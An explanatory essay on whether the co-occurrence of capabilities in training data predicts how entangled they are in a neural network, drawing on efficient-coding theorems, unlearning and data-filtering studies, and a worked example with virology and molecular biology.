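# Predicting how entangled a capability will be from its co-occurrence with other capabilities in training data

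## Entangled capabilities and the argument that data predicts them

A language model learns many capabilities in the same training process. A capability here is the ability to do one kind of task, such as translating, writing code or answering questions about viruses, or to predict one kind of text. Two capabilities are entangled to the degree that they share internal parts of the model. Entanglement matters most when someone wants to remove one capability and leave the rest intact, because changing the shared parts affects every capability that uses them.

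Developers usually remove a capability because they fear misuse, and biology is the standard example. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose Google DeepMind team reviews suspicious activity across the company's models, pointed out that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A developer who removes the dangerous use needs to know how much of the useful one will be lost with it, preferably before removing anything. At the moment, the main way to find out is to remove the capability and test what is left. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) recommends thorough testing because entanglement makes the side effects hard to predict.

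According to one argument, a developer could better predict which capabilities are entangled by looking at the training data. On this view, if its examples require two capabilities together, or never require one without the other, an efficient network will handle both with the same parts, and removing one will harm the other. The argument combines theory about neural coding with a long-held intuition among interpretability researchers (people who study the insides of networks).

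### Units, weights and ablation

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its smallest working part is a unit, or neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results together with a constant called the bias. The unit then passes on the total, though in many networks it first replaces a negative total with zero. The unit's output for a particular input is its activation. Activations change with every word the model processes, while the weights are fixed after training. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Even the small language models that Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* have 254 million parameters each.

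Training sets a model's weights by reducing the training loss, a measure of error. For a language model, the loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of one gives a loss of zero, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training program averages this loss over many words and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average. It often also adds a penalty for large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

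Ablation is the crudest way to find out what a part of a model does. The researcher sets chosen units or parameters to zero after training and sees what the model can no longer do. How much this reveals depends on whether the units are modular or mixed.

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on images with a single lit pixel. The networks had to report two numbers from one to nine, one for the region of the image the pixel is in and one for its position within that region. These numbers are the source variables, the underlying quantities that vary across the data and that the network has to represent. A unit whose activation depends only on the region is modular, while a unit whose activation depends on both the region and the position within it is mixed.

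The distinction matters for removal. Suppose a network represents two source variables, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. If it has one modular unit for each, it can lose the unit for *a* and still output *b* perfectly. If instead the first unit carries *a* + *b* and the second carries *a* − *b* + 1, the network can still recover both variables by adding and subtracting the two activations. But setting the first unit to zero when *a* and *b* are both 1 makes the network output 0 for both.

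Nobody has a list of the source variables for a real language model, so researchers infer them from the units. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to find units that track human-recognisable properties of the text. They found units, mostly in the middle layers, that seem to respond only to Python code, though their method cannot prove that a unit responds to nothing else. In the early layers, they found units that respond to many unrelated word sequences.

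Gurnee and colleagues attribute this mixing to a shortage of units. A model with more features than units must store some features as combinations of units, which is called superposition. But a shortage cannot be the whole explanation. Dorrell and colleagues' main theorem concerns networks with more units than source variables, and for some datasets the optimal solution still has mixed units. Mixed units can therefore arise in at least two ways, only one of which depends on how variables combine in the data.

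### Unlearning and collateral damage

Ablation works best when the developer knows which parts to hit. Unlearning needs no such map. It means changing a trained model so that the model loses a chosen body of knowledge and keeps the rest, and the developer specifies the job with two collections of examples: a forget set that stands for the knowledge to remove, and a retain set that stands for the knowledge to keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, is training in reverse. It adjusts the weights so that the loss on the forget set goes up. Nothing in that procedure protects the rest of the model, so researchers usually add a second term. One such method, gradient difference, minimises

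*L*(retain set) − *L*(forget set),

where *L* is the average loss on each set.

Collateral damage is the performance a model loses on knowledge the developer meant to keep. Barez and colleagues define the goal of unlearning to exclude such damage, requiring that performance on tasks "unrelated to the forget corpus" stay the same. This definition doesn't settle what should happen to related knowledge, such as medicine when the forget corpus covers biology, and one would expect the damage to appear there.

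For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with twenty questions and answers about each. They trained language models on the result, then tried to make the models forget some of the authors. When they used gradient difference to remove ten authors from Llama-2-7B, an open model, its answers about the other fictitious authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors suffered less, and its general world knowledge hardly changed. Maini and colleagues take this difference in damage as a sign of "knowledge entanglement". It may well be, but the fictitious authors share more than a subject. They all entered the model in the same late round of training and in the same question format, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the shared subject and how much from the shared training history.

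Image classifiers show something similar. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes attempts to make a network forget the class "aquarium fish", one of a broader group of fish classes. Several existing methods removed the class but also lowered the network's accuracy on the images it was supposed to keep, especially those closest to the forgotten class. This damage was likely but not unavoidable, since the paper's own method brought training accuracy on aquarium fish down to 0.00% and kept performance high elsewhere.

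Developers can also filter the data before training by leaving out chosen documents, but they must then decide where a subject ends. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) wanted a model trained on Wikipedia without knowledge of biology. They compared a weak filter that removed only the biology articles with a strict one that also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

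Sometimes filtering training data weakens one capability and barely affects others. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models to predict hidden pieces of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words, with and without viral proteins in the data. At three billion parameters, leaving out the viral proteins lowered the model's rank correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations by 0.124 on average. The loss on non-viral sequences changed by at most 0.008 at any model size.

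It would be easy to conclude that viral and non-viral proteins use separate units, and I don't think that follows.

 

The result shows that viral data was not necessary for the models to do well on non-viral proteins. The unfiltered model could still use many of the same units for both kinds of protein. If a unit is necessary for modeling non-viral proteins, training on those proteins will develop it whether or not the data also includes viral ones.

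### Two claims in one argument

The argument that data predicts damage has two links, and either can hold while the other fails.

The first claim is that the joint distribution of capabilities in the training data, meaning which combinations occur and how often, determines which capabilities share units. It rests mainly on a theorem by Dorrell and colleagues, which states when an economical network will keep its source variables in separate units. The second claim is that shared units cause collateral damage. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) propose a version of this claim as a hypothesis: if the forget and retain sets are highly entangled in the model's internal representation, trying to erase one will accidentally erase the other.

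Training data might predict where two capabilities overlap even if the overlap doesn't predict what breaks when one is removed. This could happen if the removal method left the shared units alone, or repaired them by training on the retain set as it went. There is some evidence that the method matters in this way. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports correlations between how strongly a fact is tied to other facts in a model and how well the model recalls it. Before unlearning, the average correlations were between 0.39 and 0.51, so well-connected facts were easier to recall. After a form of gradient ascent, they were between −0.14 and −0.25. After a different method, which overrides the model's answers, the correlation was weaker but still positive. These results show that the same entanglement can go with opposite effects on recall, but the correlations are modest and concern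 facts inside the forget set, so they don't measure collateral damage.

If the second claim is true and the first is false, sharing would do harm, but something other than the data would determine what gets shared. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how models learn, not what they learn. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same Wikipedia text and got different degrees of entanglement by changing the training procedure. Data alone therefore cannot determine which capabilities share units, so the first claim has to be limited to ordinary training, in which nobody steers particular knowledge into particular parts of the network.

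Another gap in the argument is that the theorem is about source variables, and a capability is not a source variable. Answering virology questions presumably depends on many source variables, including some that have little to do with viruses, such as whatever the model uses to parse a question. Applying the theorem to two capabilities requires identifying the variables each depends on, and nobody knows how to list these for ordinary text.

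Researchers can test the first claim by changing the data and then inspecting the units, and the second by holding the data fixed, changing the amount of sharing and measuring the damage. Wybitul and colleagues point out that earlier studies of entanglement varied the composition of the data or the unlearning algorithm and kept the model fixed, which left the model's own entanglement confounded with other factors. Experiments that record only test scores before and after removal, such as scores in virology, bear on both claims together. If the prediction fails, either claim could be wrong. If it succeeds, the success might have nothing to do with units, because training on a forget set that happens to contain ordinary medical text will damage a model's medical ability however its units are arranged.

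### Three meanings of co-occurrence

People use "co-occurrence" for at least three different quantities. It can mean that two topics often appear in the same stretch of text. It can mean that they are correlated, so that the presence of one makes the other more likely. Or it can mean their joint range, which is the set of combinations that occur at all, however rarely.

A plot of two variables against each other shows their joint range, and the most extreme combinations of values are the corners of a rectangle. The variables are range independent if every corner contains some data. If one corner is empty because those two extreme values never occur together, the data have a missing corner.

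An invented example shows how the three meanings differ. It uses three collections of 1,000 documents each, in which a document may require Latin, law, both or neither.

| Collection | Both | Latin only | Law only | Neither | Correlation | Missing corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 | none |
| B | 90 | 10 | 10 | 890 | 0.89 | none |
| C | 10 | 0 | 490 | 500 | 0.10 | Latin without law |

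In collection A, 81% of the documents require both Latin and law, but the correlation between the two is zero because law is equally common in documents with and without Latin. In collection B, only 9% of the documents require both, but 90% of the documents that require Latin also require law. In collection C, very few documents require both and the correlation is weak, although every document that requires Latin also requires law.

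Counts of joint appearances would predict the most entanglement in A, and correlations would predict the most in B. However, if Latin and law are the two source variables and the network is of the simple kind that the theorem covers, the condition that Dorrell and colleagues derive predicts separate units for A and B and at least some mixed units for C. In the theory, entanglement depends mostly on joint range and less on correlation, and the raw frequency of joint appearance has no separate effect.

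This makes rare documents important. Ten documents that require Latin and no law are enough to fill a corner in collection B, and in the theorem one would be enough, because it assumes that the network reproduces every data point perfectly. Dorrell and colleagues also show that a network with some tolerance for error ignores combinations of very low probability. In a large collection of web text, almost any two subjects will appear together in some documents, and each will appear without the other in some. A forecast from the joint range therefore depends heavily on how rare a combination must be for the network to ignore it.

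## When two variables share units in an efficient network

The theory behind these forecasts came from neuroscience, where researchers have long wondered why some brain cells respond to one thing, such as an animal's position, while others respond to a mixture. The theory attributes the difference to energy efficiency. A brain cell uses energy when it fires, and it can't fire at a negative rate. Many artificial networks have rough counterparts to both constraints. They replace negative totals with zero, an operation known as ReLU, and their training penalizes large weights, which encourages efficiency.

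Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, showed that the two constraints can be enough to produce modular units. Their first theorem assumes that the source variables are statistically independent, so the value of one carries no information about the others. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the variables plus a bias, and its activation cannot be negative. Energy is the average squared activation, summed over the units. The total variance of the activations must equal a set value *C*, because otherwise the network could minimize energy by keeping every activation at zero. Under these conditions, the codes with the lowest energy contain only modular units.

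The core of the proof is one formula. If every variable has mean zero and variance σ², and runs from −*a* to *a*, the lowest energy that a given set of weights allows is

(1 + *a*²/σ²) *C* + *a*² *P*.

The first term is the same for every code. *P* is the sum, over all units, of the product of the sizes of the unit's weights on each pair of different variables, with each pair counted twice. It is zero if no unit has nonzero weights on two different variables, and positive otherwise.

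Whittington and colleagues trained small linear networks on data built from six independent variables. The hidden units became modular when all the constraints were in place, but were mixed if any one was dropped. The researchers also trained deeper ReLU networks on inputs distorted by cubing. In these networks, the early layers stayed mixed and the later ones became modular, presumably because the early layers had to undo the distortion first.

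### The price of a mixed unit

Independence is a strong condition, and few subjects in a collection of text would meet it. Dorrell and colleagues looked for a condition that covers any dataset. Their network is a linear autoencoder, which turns the source variables into activations and then turns the activations back into the variables, using nothing but weighted sums. If the list **s** holds the variables for one data point and the list **z** holds the activations, the network must satisfy

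**z** = **W**ᵢₙ**s** + **b**ᵢₙ,  **s** = **W**ₒᵤₜ**z** + **b**ₒᵤₜ,  **z** ≥ 0.

The two **W**s are tables of weights and the two **b**s are lists of biases. The first equation encodes the variables, the second demands that the network recover them exactly for every data point, and the third rules out negative activations. Among all the networks that pass, the theory picks the one with the smallest value of

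average of ‖**z**‖² + λ(‖**W**ᵢₙ‖² + ‖**W**ₒᵤₜ‖²),

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries. The number λ sets the price of large weights relative to the price of activity.

Suppose there are just two variables, *s*₁ and *s*₂. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that both have mean zero, that they are uncorrelated, and that each runs equally far above and below zero. A mixed unit has the activation

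*z* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *b*.

The bias *b* is there only to keep *z* from going negative. A larger bias than necessary wastes energy, so the best choice is the smallest one that works, *b* = −min(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂), with the minimum taken over the data points. If we replace the mixed unit with two modular ones, *w*₁*s*₁ + *b*₁ and *w*₂*s*₂ + *b*₂, each needs a bias just large enough for its own variable.

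The average of the square of *z* is its variance plus *b*². Because the variables are uncorrelated, the variance of the mixed unit equals the variances of the two modular units added together. Those terms cancel when we compare the two designs, and only the biases remain. The mixed unit is cheaper exactly when

*b*² < *b*₁² + *b*₂².

The comparison now depends on whether any data point has both weighted variables at their lowest. If one does, the mixed unit needs a bias of *b*₁ + *b*₂. Its square is *b*₁² + *b*₂² + 2*b*₁*b*₂, which is more than the *b*₁² + *b*₂² for two separate units, so the mixed unit is always less efficient. If none does, a smaller bias is enough and the mixed unit may be more efficient.

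Two toy datasets illustrate the point. Each has four equally common data points and two uncorrelated variables. The modular code uses *s*₁ and *s*₂, each plus a bias. The mixed code uses (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, each plus a bias. Dividing by √2 gives the two codes the same weight penalty, so they differ only in activity.

| Data points (*s*₁, *s*₂) | Energy of the modular code | Energy of the mixed code |
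|---|---|---|
| Corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| Corners of a diamond: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the diamond, each variable reaches its extremes only when the other is zero. The mixed units need a bias of only 0.71, while the modular units still need 1.

### The exact condition

Theorem 2.1 in the paper by Dorrell and colleagues drops the simplifying assumptions and allows any finite dataset and any number of variables, as long as the network has more units than variables. Measure each variable from its own average, and choose its sign so that its minimum is no farther from the average than its maximum. Let **w** be the list of weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that a candidate mixed unit gives to the variables. The optimal code is modular if and only if every such candidate satisfies

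(min **w**·**s**)² + Σ *w*ⱼ*w*ₖ cov(*s*ⱼ, *s*ₖ) > Σ (*w*ⱼ min *s*ⱼ)².

Here **w**·**s** is the weighted sum *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …, and each minimum is the lowest value over the dataset. The covariance, cov(*s*ⱼ, *s*ₖ), is the average product of two variables. The sum on the left runs over all ordered pairs of different variables, so it counts each pair twice, and the sum on the right runs over individual variables.

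The inequality adds a covariance term to the earlier bias comparison. The first term is the squared bias of the mixed unit, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared biases of the modular units that could replace it. The covariance term is needed because a mixed unit whose two parts rise together has larger peaks, which squaring penalizes more heavily. If even one choice of **w** violates the inequality, the optimal code contains at least some mixed units.

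Whether variables share units does not depend on λ, the strength of the weight penalty. If the network encodes each variable with a fixed strength, the penalty on input weights is the same however the network arranges them. The penalty on output weights is lowest when the variables' patterns of weights across the units are at right angles to each other, as they always are in a modular code. So if every mixed unit wastes activity, splitting one up lowers the activity penalty without raising the lowest possible weight penalty. If some mixture would save activity, the network can add a small amount of it to a modular code. The activity penalty then falls in proportion to the amount added, while the weight penalty barely changes because it starts at its minimum. For any λ, a small enough amount of mixing therefore lowers the total penalty.

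As a corollary, if every pair of variables is range independent, the optimal code is modular, whatever the correlations. Take two variables that are each 1 or −1 equally often and disagree in only 1% of the data. Their correlation is 0.98, but an efficient network still represents them in separate units. A unit that computes their difference has an energy of 4.04, including its bias, while the two separate units have a total energy of 4. A stronger correlation narrows this gap, which closes only when the variables never disagree.

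When some of the corners are missing, covariance can determine whether the optimal code is mixed or modular. For example, suppose 28 data points are spread over six positions, with five at each of (1, 0.4), (0.4, 1), (−1, −0.4) and (−0.4, −1), and four at each of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance is zero. For a unit that adds the two variables, the left side of the inequality is 1.4² = 1.96 and the right side is 2, so the optimal code is mixed. If the first four positions instead have six points each and the last two have two each, the same six combinations occur, but the covariance is 0.2, the left side rises to 2.36, and the optimal code is modular. Here a positive correlation separates the variables, the opposite of what one would expect from counting joint appearances.

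Dorrell and colleagues also turn the condition into a picture. For two variables, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the distances from each average to the minimum, and let *c* be the covariance. These numbers form the table

**F** = [ *m*₁²  −*c* ; −*c*  *m*₂² ],

with the semicolon separating its two rows. The points **y** for which **y**ᵀ**F**⁻¹**y** = 1 usually trace an ellipse. Now stretch a rubber band around the data. The region inside the band is the convex hull, and Theorem 2.2 says that the optimal code is modular if and only if the hull encloses the ellipse. For both toy datasets above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square goes around the circle, while the diamond lies inside it.

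This test needs care with rare variables. When *c* is large compared with *m*₁*m*₂, the curve is no longer an ellipse and runs off to infinity. The code doesn't always mix the variables in this case. Dorrell and colleagues conclude that it must, but that contradicts their own corollary. Collection B in the earlier Latin-and-law example is such a case. Each subject appears in 10% of the documents, usually together with the other, and all four combinations occur. Two separate units use 0.2 units of energy, compared with 0.38 for a unit that adds the variables and 1.02 for one that subtracts them. The inequality and the corollary both correctly predict that separate units use less. Capabilities that few documents require will often fall into this regime, where the inequality is more reliable than the curve.

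### Never together and never apart

Which corner is missing also matters. Suppose that Latin and law each appear in 10% of documents, but never in the same one. The combination of both is missing, so the variables are not range independent. Total activity averages 0.2 whether one unit is active for either subject or each subject has its own unit. Other mixtures are less efficient, so merging the two gives the network no advantage.

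Whittington and colleagues prove something similar for categories. In the most efficient code for their setting, each unit represents at most one category, even though exactly one category is present at a time.

In collection C, by contrast, every document that requires Latin also requires law, so a unit that computes law minus Latin never goes negative and needs no bias. It is active only in the 49% of documents that require law alone, so its average activity is 0.49. Separate units for law and Latin average 0.50 and 0.01, for a total of 0.51, so the mixed unit is more efficient by 0.02.

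So for subjects that are usually absent, the theory implies that entangling two of them saves energy if one never appears without the other, but not if the two never appear together. In collection C the saving is only about 4% of the energy of the two units, because Latin is rare, and a real training process might easily fail to achieve it.

### Cutting corners in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues first checked the theorem in the linear networks it describes. They built a dataset whose hull enclosed the ellipse, then removed one critical data point so that it no longer did. The optimal code changed from modular to mixed. They then generated many datasets, found the optimal code for each, and measured how far the most mixed unit's weights pointed away from the nearest single variable. The theorem correctly predicted which datasets had modular codes. The size of the violation also predicted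 well how mixed the code was, although the theorem only covers whether a code is modular.

The rival hypothesis is that statistical dependence of any kind causes mixing. To test it, they needed a measure of dependence that works for any pattern in the data, and they used normalised source multiinformation, or NSI. It rests on entropy, written *H*, which measures how uncertain a variable is. For variables *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on,

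NSI = (sum of the *H*(*s*ⱼ) − *H*(all variables jointly)) / (sum of the *H*(*s*ⱼ) − largest *H*(*s*ⱼ)).

NSI is 0 when variables are independent. For two variables, it reaches 1 when the more uncertain variable fully determines the other. Collection B has an NSI of 0.73 and collection C only 0.12, so NSI ranks them in the same order as correlation does, which is the opposite of the order the theorem predicts. On the generated datasets, dependence did not predict which codes were modular.

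The theorem covers only linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues tested trends in nonlinear ones. They raised the NSI of the training data by cutting away a corner of the joint range, by removing data from the middle while leaving the corners in place, or by adding correlation while keeping every combination. If the joint range matters most, cutting away a corner should cause much more mixing than the other changes at the same NSI.

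They scored modularity by measuring how much each unit's activation reveals about one variable once the other variables are known. Without that condition, a unit that encodes only one variable would also seem to encode every variable correlated with that one.

One test was the lit-pixel task, in which a network reports which region a lit pixel is in and its position within that region. The network had 81 inputs, 25 hidden ReLU units and two outputs, and the training loss included penalties on activity and weights. When the data included all 81 combinations of region and position, the hidden units split into two groups, one for each variable. Without the nonnegativity and energy constraints, units mixed the two variables even though the variables were independent in these data.

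Cutting a corner off the data then produced mixed units. Removing combinations along the diagonals, starting from the centre, produced none, even in the extreme case where the last removals took one data point from each corner. Duplicating data along the diagonal, which adds correlation, caused less mixing than a corner cut with the same mutual information.

Removing a single corner point did not break modularity in this task because the hull's new edge stayed outside the ellipse. Measured from their averages, the two variables run from −4 to 4, so the ellipse is very nearly a circle of radius 4. The new edge, which cuts across the corner where the point was removed, is still about 5 from the centre. When variables take many values, a missing combination of extremes is therefore only a warning sign. Whether modularity breaks depends on how much of the surrounding region is also missing.

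The second test used a nonlinear autoencoder with three source variables of 21 values each and six units in its narrowest layer. The third used Isaac3D, a set of realistic images with known source variables. Dorrell and colleagues varied six of them, which gave 12,288 images, and trained an autoencoder with twelve internal units that could each take only ten values. This network didn't have the theorem's nonnegativity constraint, though its heavy weight penalty and coarse units tend to have a similar effect. In both tests, corner cutting reduced modularity much more than range-preserving correlation or the removal of central data did.

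The results agree across three quite different networks, which is encouraging. But all three networks had only a few source variables, which the researchers knew and controlled, and explicit penalties or restrictions that pushed them towards economical codes. Making the variables dependent while sparing the corners also did some harm. The experiments support the view that joint range matters more than correlation, but give less support to the view that correlation is harmless.

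### Networks with memory

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at each time step, so its source variables change as it runs. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two waves of different frequencies. If one frequency is exactly twice the other, the two waves are never at their lowest together, because the fast wave is always at its peak when the slow one is at its trough. That corner of their joint range is missing, so the theory predicts that units will mix the two waves. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the theory predicts modular units.

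Proofs exist for both cases, and the first case extends to any whole-number ratio. The proofs assume that recurrent weights are heavily penalized and that the task runs forever. For other ratios, such as 3 to 2, proofs exist only for special cases. The trained networks were modular at these ratios, since the waves come close enough to the corners. Nonlinear recurrent networks that had to combine two input frequencies followed the same pattern.

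Pure waves are very different from ordinary data, so another experiment used one network, the teacher, to generate data for a second, the student. The teacher had two hidden units, and the researchers chose its inputs to control the joint distribution of the two activations. The student had 64 ReLU units and learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs from 10,000 sequences. Removing the corners of the teacher's distribution made the student's units mixed. Making the corners sparser also mixed them, but more slowly. The units stayed modular when the researchers added dependence between the activations but left the corners intact.

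The sparse-corner result matters most for text, where combinations are more often rare than absent. Under the strict theorem, removing points from a corner should have no effect until none are left, but in a trained network the effect starts earlier.

The work was originally motivated by a conflict between two studies of grid cells, which are brain cells that fire in a regular lattice of positions as an animal moves around. Butler and colleagues (2019) found that rewards rotated the lattice but the cells still encoded only space. Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that the lattice warped towards the rewards, so the cells encoded both space and reward. Reward and position were statistically dependent in both experiments. But in the first, rewards sometimes appeared at random places, so every combination of position and reward was possible. In the second, the possible reward positions stayed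 the same all day.

Dorrell and colleagues recreated the contrast in linear recurrent networks that tracked their own position and the direction to a reward in a small room. The reward was in a random place in some rooms and in one of two fixed places in the others. The units stayed modular as the share of rooms with fixed reward places rose, and became mixed only when that share reached 100%. This is close to the sharp switch in the theorem and unlike the gradual decline in the teacher-student experiment. The effect of a sparse corner evidently depends on the network and the task.

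A unit can look mixed when it encodes a single variable that the experimenter doesn't know about. In one simulation from the same paper, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each unit encoded one object. An experimenter who didn't know about the third object would find units that respond to both of the others and would call them mixed. Those units encode the third object, whose position is informative about the other two.

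Something similar happens in real brains. *INTENSE* (2026), an analysis of recordings from brain cells in moving animals, attributes about 40% of apparently mixed responses to correlations between the animals' behaviours. The problem is probably worse in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the source variables.

### What the proofs leave out

A single rare data point can fill a corner only because the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, and Dorrell and colleagues say that some of their more surprising conclusions depend on that assumption.

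In an appendix, the researchers relax the assumption that the network reconstructs the data perfectly. The data are again the four corners of a square, but one corner has a probability of 0.01 and the other three are equally likely. With a high penalty on errors, the network reconstructs all four corners and its units are modular. With a lower penalty, it fails to reconstruct the rare corner and uses mixed units for the other three. The researchers leave the general relation between rarity and mixing to future work.

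In the earlier example of two variables that disagree in 1% of the data, separate units had an advantage of 0.04 on a total of 4. If the variables disagreed in only 0.1% of the data, the advantage would be 0.004. A network to which the theorem applies exactly would still use separate units, but one that tolerates errors may do better by ignoring the disagreements.

A second restriction is that the main theorem treats each source variable as a single number. Dorrell and colleagues prove, however, that range independence is also sufficient for modular units when each source has several dimensions, such as a position on a circle, and when the activity cost uses almost any power greater than one instead of the square. For these cases, they cannot show how much of a corner can be missing before the units mix.

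The assumption of linear encoding is harder to relax. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof of their second theorem, Whittington and colleagues published a correction that limits the theorem to linear codes and gives a counterexample for nonlinear ones. The counterexample uses two independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The code rotates them by 45 degrees, then represents each rotated variable with two units, one for positive values and one for negative values, so neither unit needs a bias. All four units respond to both original variables, and their mean squared activities sum to 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total size of output weights.

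This result does not refute the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues, which openly states its linear assumption, but it shows how much the theorem depends on that assumption. Without the rotation, the same construction gives four modular units that also have an energy of 2/3. In this example, paired units use less energy than unpaired ones, and mixed and modular pairs use the same amount. ReLU networks can build such pairs, so for them the support for the theorem's conclusion comes from the experiments and not from the proof.

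The original analysis assumes that the network receives the source variables directly, but real networks receive pixels or words, in which the variables are already blended. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, three of the same researchers (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) analyse such inputs, written as **x** = **As**, where each column of the matrix **A** is the direction in which one variable appears in the input. If the directions are at right angles, the earlier condition holds. If two of them partly align, the weight penalty encourages the network to align its encodings of those variables too. This can make the network mix variables it would otherwise have kept apart, or separate variables it would otherwise have mixed.

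The new paper also gives an exact condition for this case, but this one depends on the directions in **A** as well as the joint range. Two datasets with identical source variables can therefore lead to different units if the variables are represented more similarly in one than in the other. A forecast from text would require knowing both which subjects occur together and how similar they are in the network's input, for instance because they share vocabulary.

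*Convex Efficient Coding* also strengthens the case for studying single units. Rotating a network's activations changes what each unit does, but usually not what the network can compute. Forbidding negative activations rules out most of these rotations. If the units' responses differ enough from each other, every optimal network has the same set of unit responses.

### Mixed units with separable functions

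Two functions may be separable even if a forecast of mixed units is correct. In the linear autoencoder, the network must recover every source variable from the activations by weighted sums, whether the code is mixed or modular. The variables are therefore still present as separate directions in activation space, even when no unit is dedicated to one of them. The theorem is about whether those directions line up with units.

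In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this distinction by ablation. They trained recurrent networks on eleven tasks from cognitive psychology and compared two that have no computation in common. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. They looked for a part of the network whose removal would damage the first task and spare the second, and for another part with the reverse effect. Their score rises as the damage becomes more selective.

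The test used networks with two kinds of unit. Softplus units, a smoothed version of ReLU, never have negative activations, but tanh units can.

| What the researchers removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units, chosen by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions, after a rotation of the activations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions, after a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

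The first row fits the theory well. When activations can't be negative, many units specialise, and removing them hurts mainly one task. When activations can be negative, a mixed unit doesn't need a bias that makes the network less efficient, and removing whole units doesn't separate the tasks at all. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonnegativity, because softplus and tanh units differ in other ways, such as the ceiling on tanh activations.

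The rest of the tanh column complicates the link from mixed units to collateral damage. When Saha and colleagues stopped treating units as the natural parts of the network, they found partly separate functions in what had looked thoroughly entangled unit by unit. Setting units to zero in such a network would do a lot of collateral damage, but removing the right directions would do less, so shared units best predict the damage from methods that act on units.

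However, the separation was incomplete, and finding it required training data from both tasks. The tanh network never scored as high as the softplus network, even with the more general map. The two tasks were also easy to separate because neither needs anything the other computes, which is unlikely to be true of virology and the rest of biology.

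## Virology and molecular biology as a worked example

Using the theorem to make a forecast about text means choosing two capabilities and counting how often documents require each. Virology and molecular biology make a good pair because much of what scientists write about viruses concerns genes and proteins, which molecular biology studies, while most molecular biology has nothing to do with viruses.

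Let *s*₁ be 1 if a document calls on virology and 0 if it doesn't, and let *s*₂ do the same for molecular biology. Suppose that 90% of documents call on neither, 8% on molecular biology alone, 2% on both, and none on virology alone. These shares are invented. Real documents probably do rarely call on virology without molecular biology, but the zero exaggerates this.

The missing corner is virology without molecular biology. A missing corner is only a warning sign, so the next step is to check the inequality. The averages of the two variables are 0.02 and 0.10, and their covariance is 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.018. The natural candidate for a mixed unit is **w** = (−1, 1), which computes molecular biology minus virology. That difference is 1 in 8% of documents and 0 in all the others, so its lowest value is 0.08 below its average. The left side of the inequality is

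0.08² − 2 × 0.018 = 0.0064 − 0.036 = −0.0296,

and the right side is 0.02² + 0.10² = 0.0104. The left side is smaller, so the optimal code has at least some mixed units.

One such code uses *z*₁ = *s*₁ and *z*₂ = *s*₂ − *s*₁. The network recovers virology from *z*₁ and molecular biology from *z*₁ + *z*₂. Neither unit goes negative, so neither needs a bias. Each unit is always 0 or 1, so its mean squared activation is the share of documents in which it is active, and the activity cost is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. For two modular units, it is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. The mixed code's total is lower because it activates one unit instead of two on documents that need both subjects.

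The comparison leaves out the penalty on weights. The squares of the mixed code's input and output weights add up to 6, against 4 for the modular code, so this mixed code is better only if λ, the strength of the penalty, is below 0.01. When λ is larger, the network can mix less. If the second unit computes *s*₂ − *c* × *s*₁ and the rest of the code keeps its scale, the best value of *c* is 1/(1 + 100λ), which is one half when λ is 0.01 and about 0.09 when λ is 0.1. The best *c* never reaches zero, as the theorem requires, but it can be small, so a forecast of "some mixing" could mean very little mixing.

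### Removing one unit

The table shows the effect of ablating each unit of the mixed code. In each pair of numbers, the first is for virology and the second is for molecular biology.

| Document calls on | Share | Correct output | Output without *z*₁ | Output without *z*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Molecular biology alone | 8% | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both | 2% | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

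Without *z*₁, the network loses virology completely. It also loses molecular biology, but only on the fifth of molecular biology documents that also require virology. Without *z*₂, the network keeps all of virology but loses molecular biology on the other four fifths.

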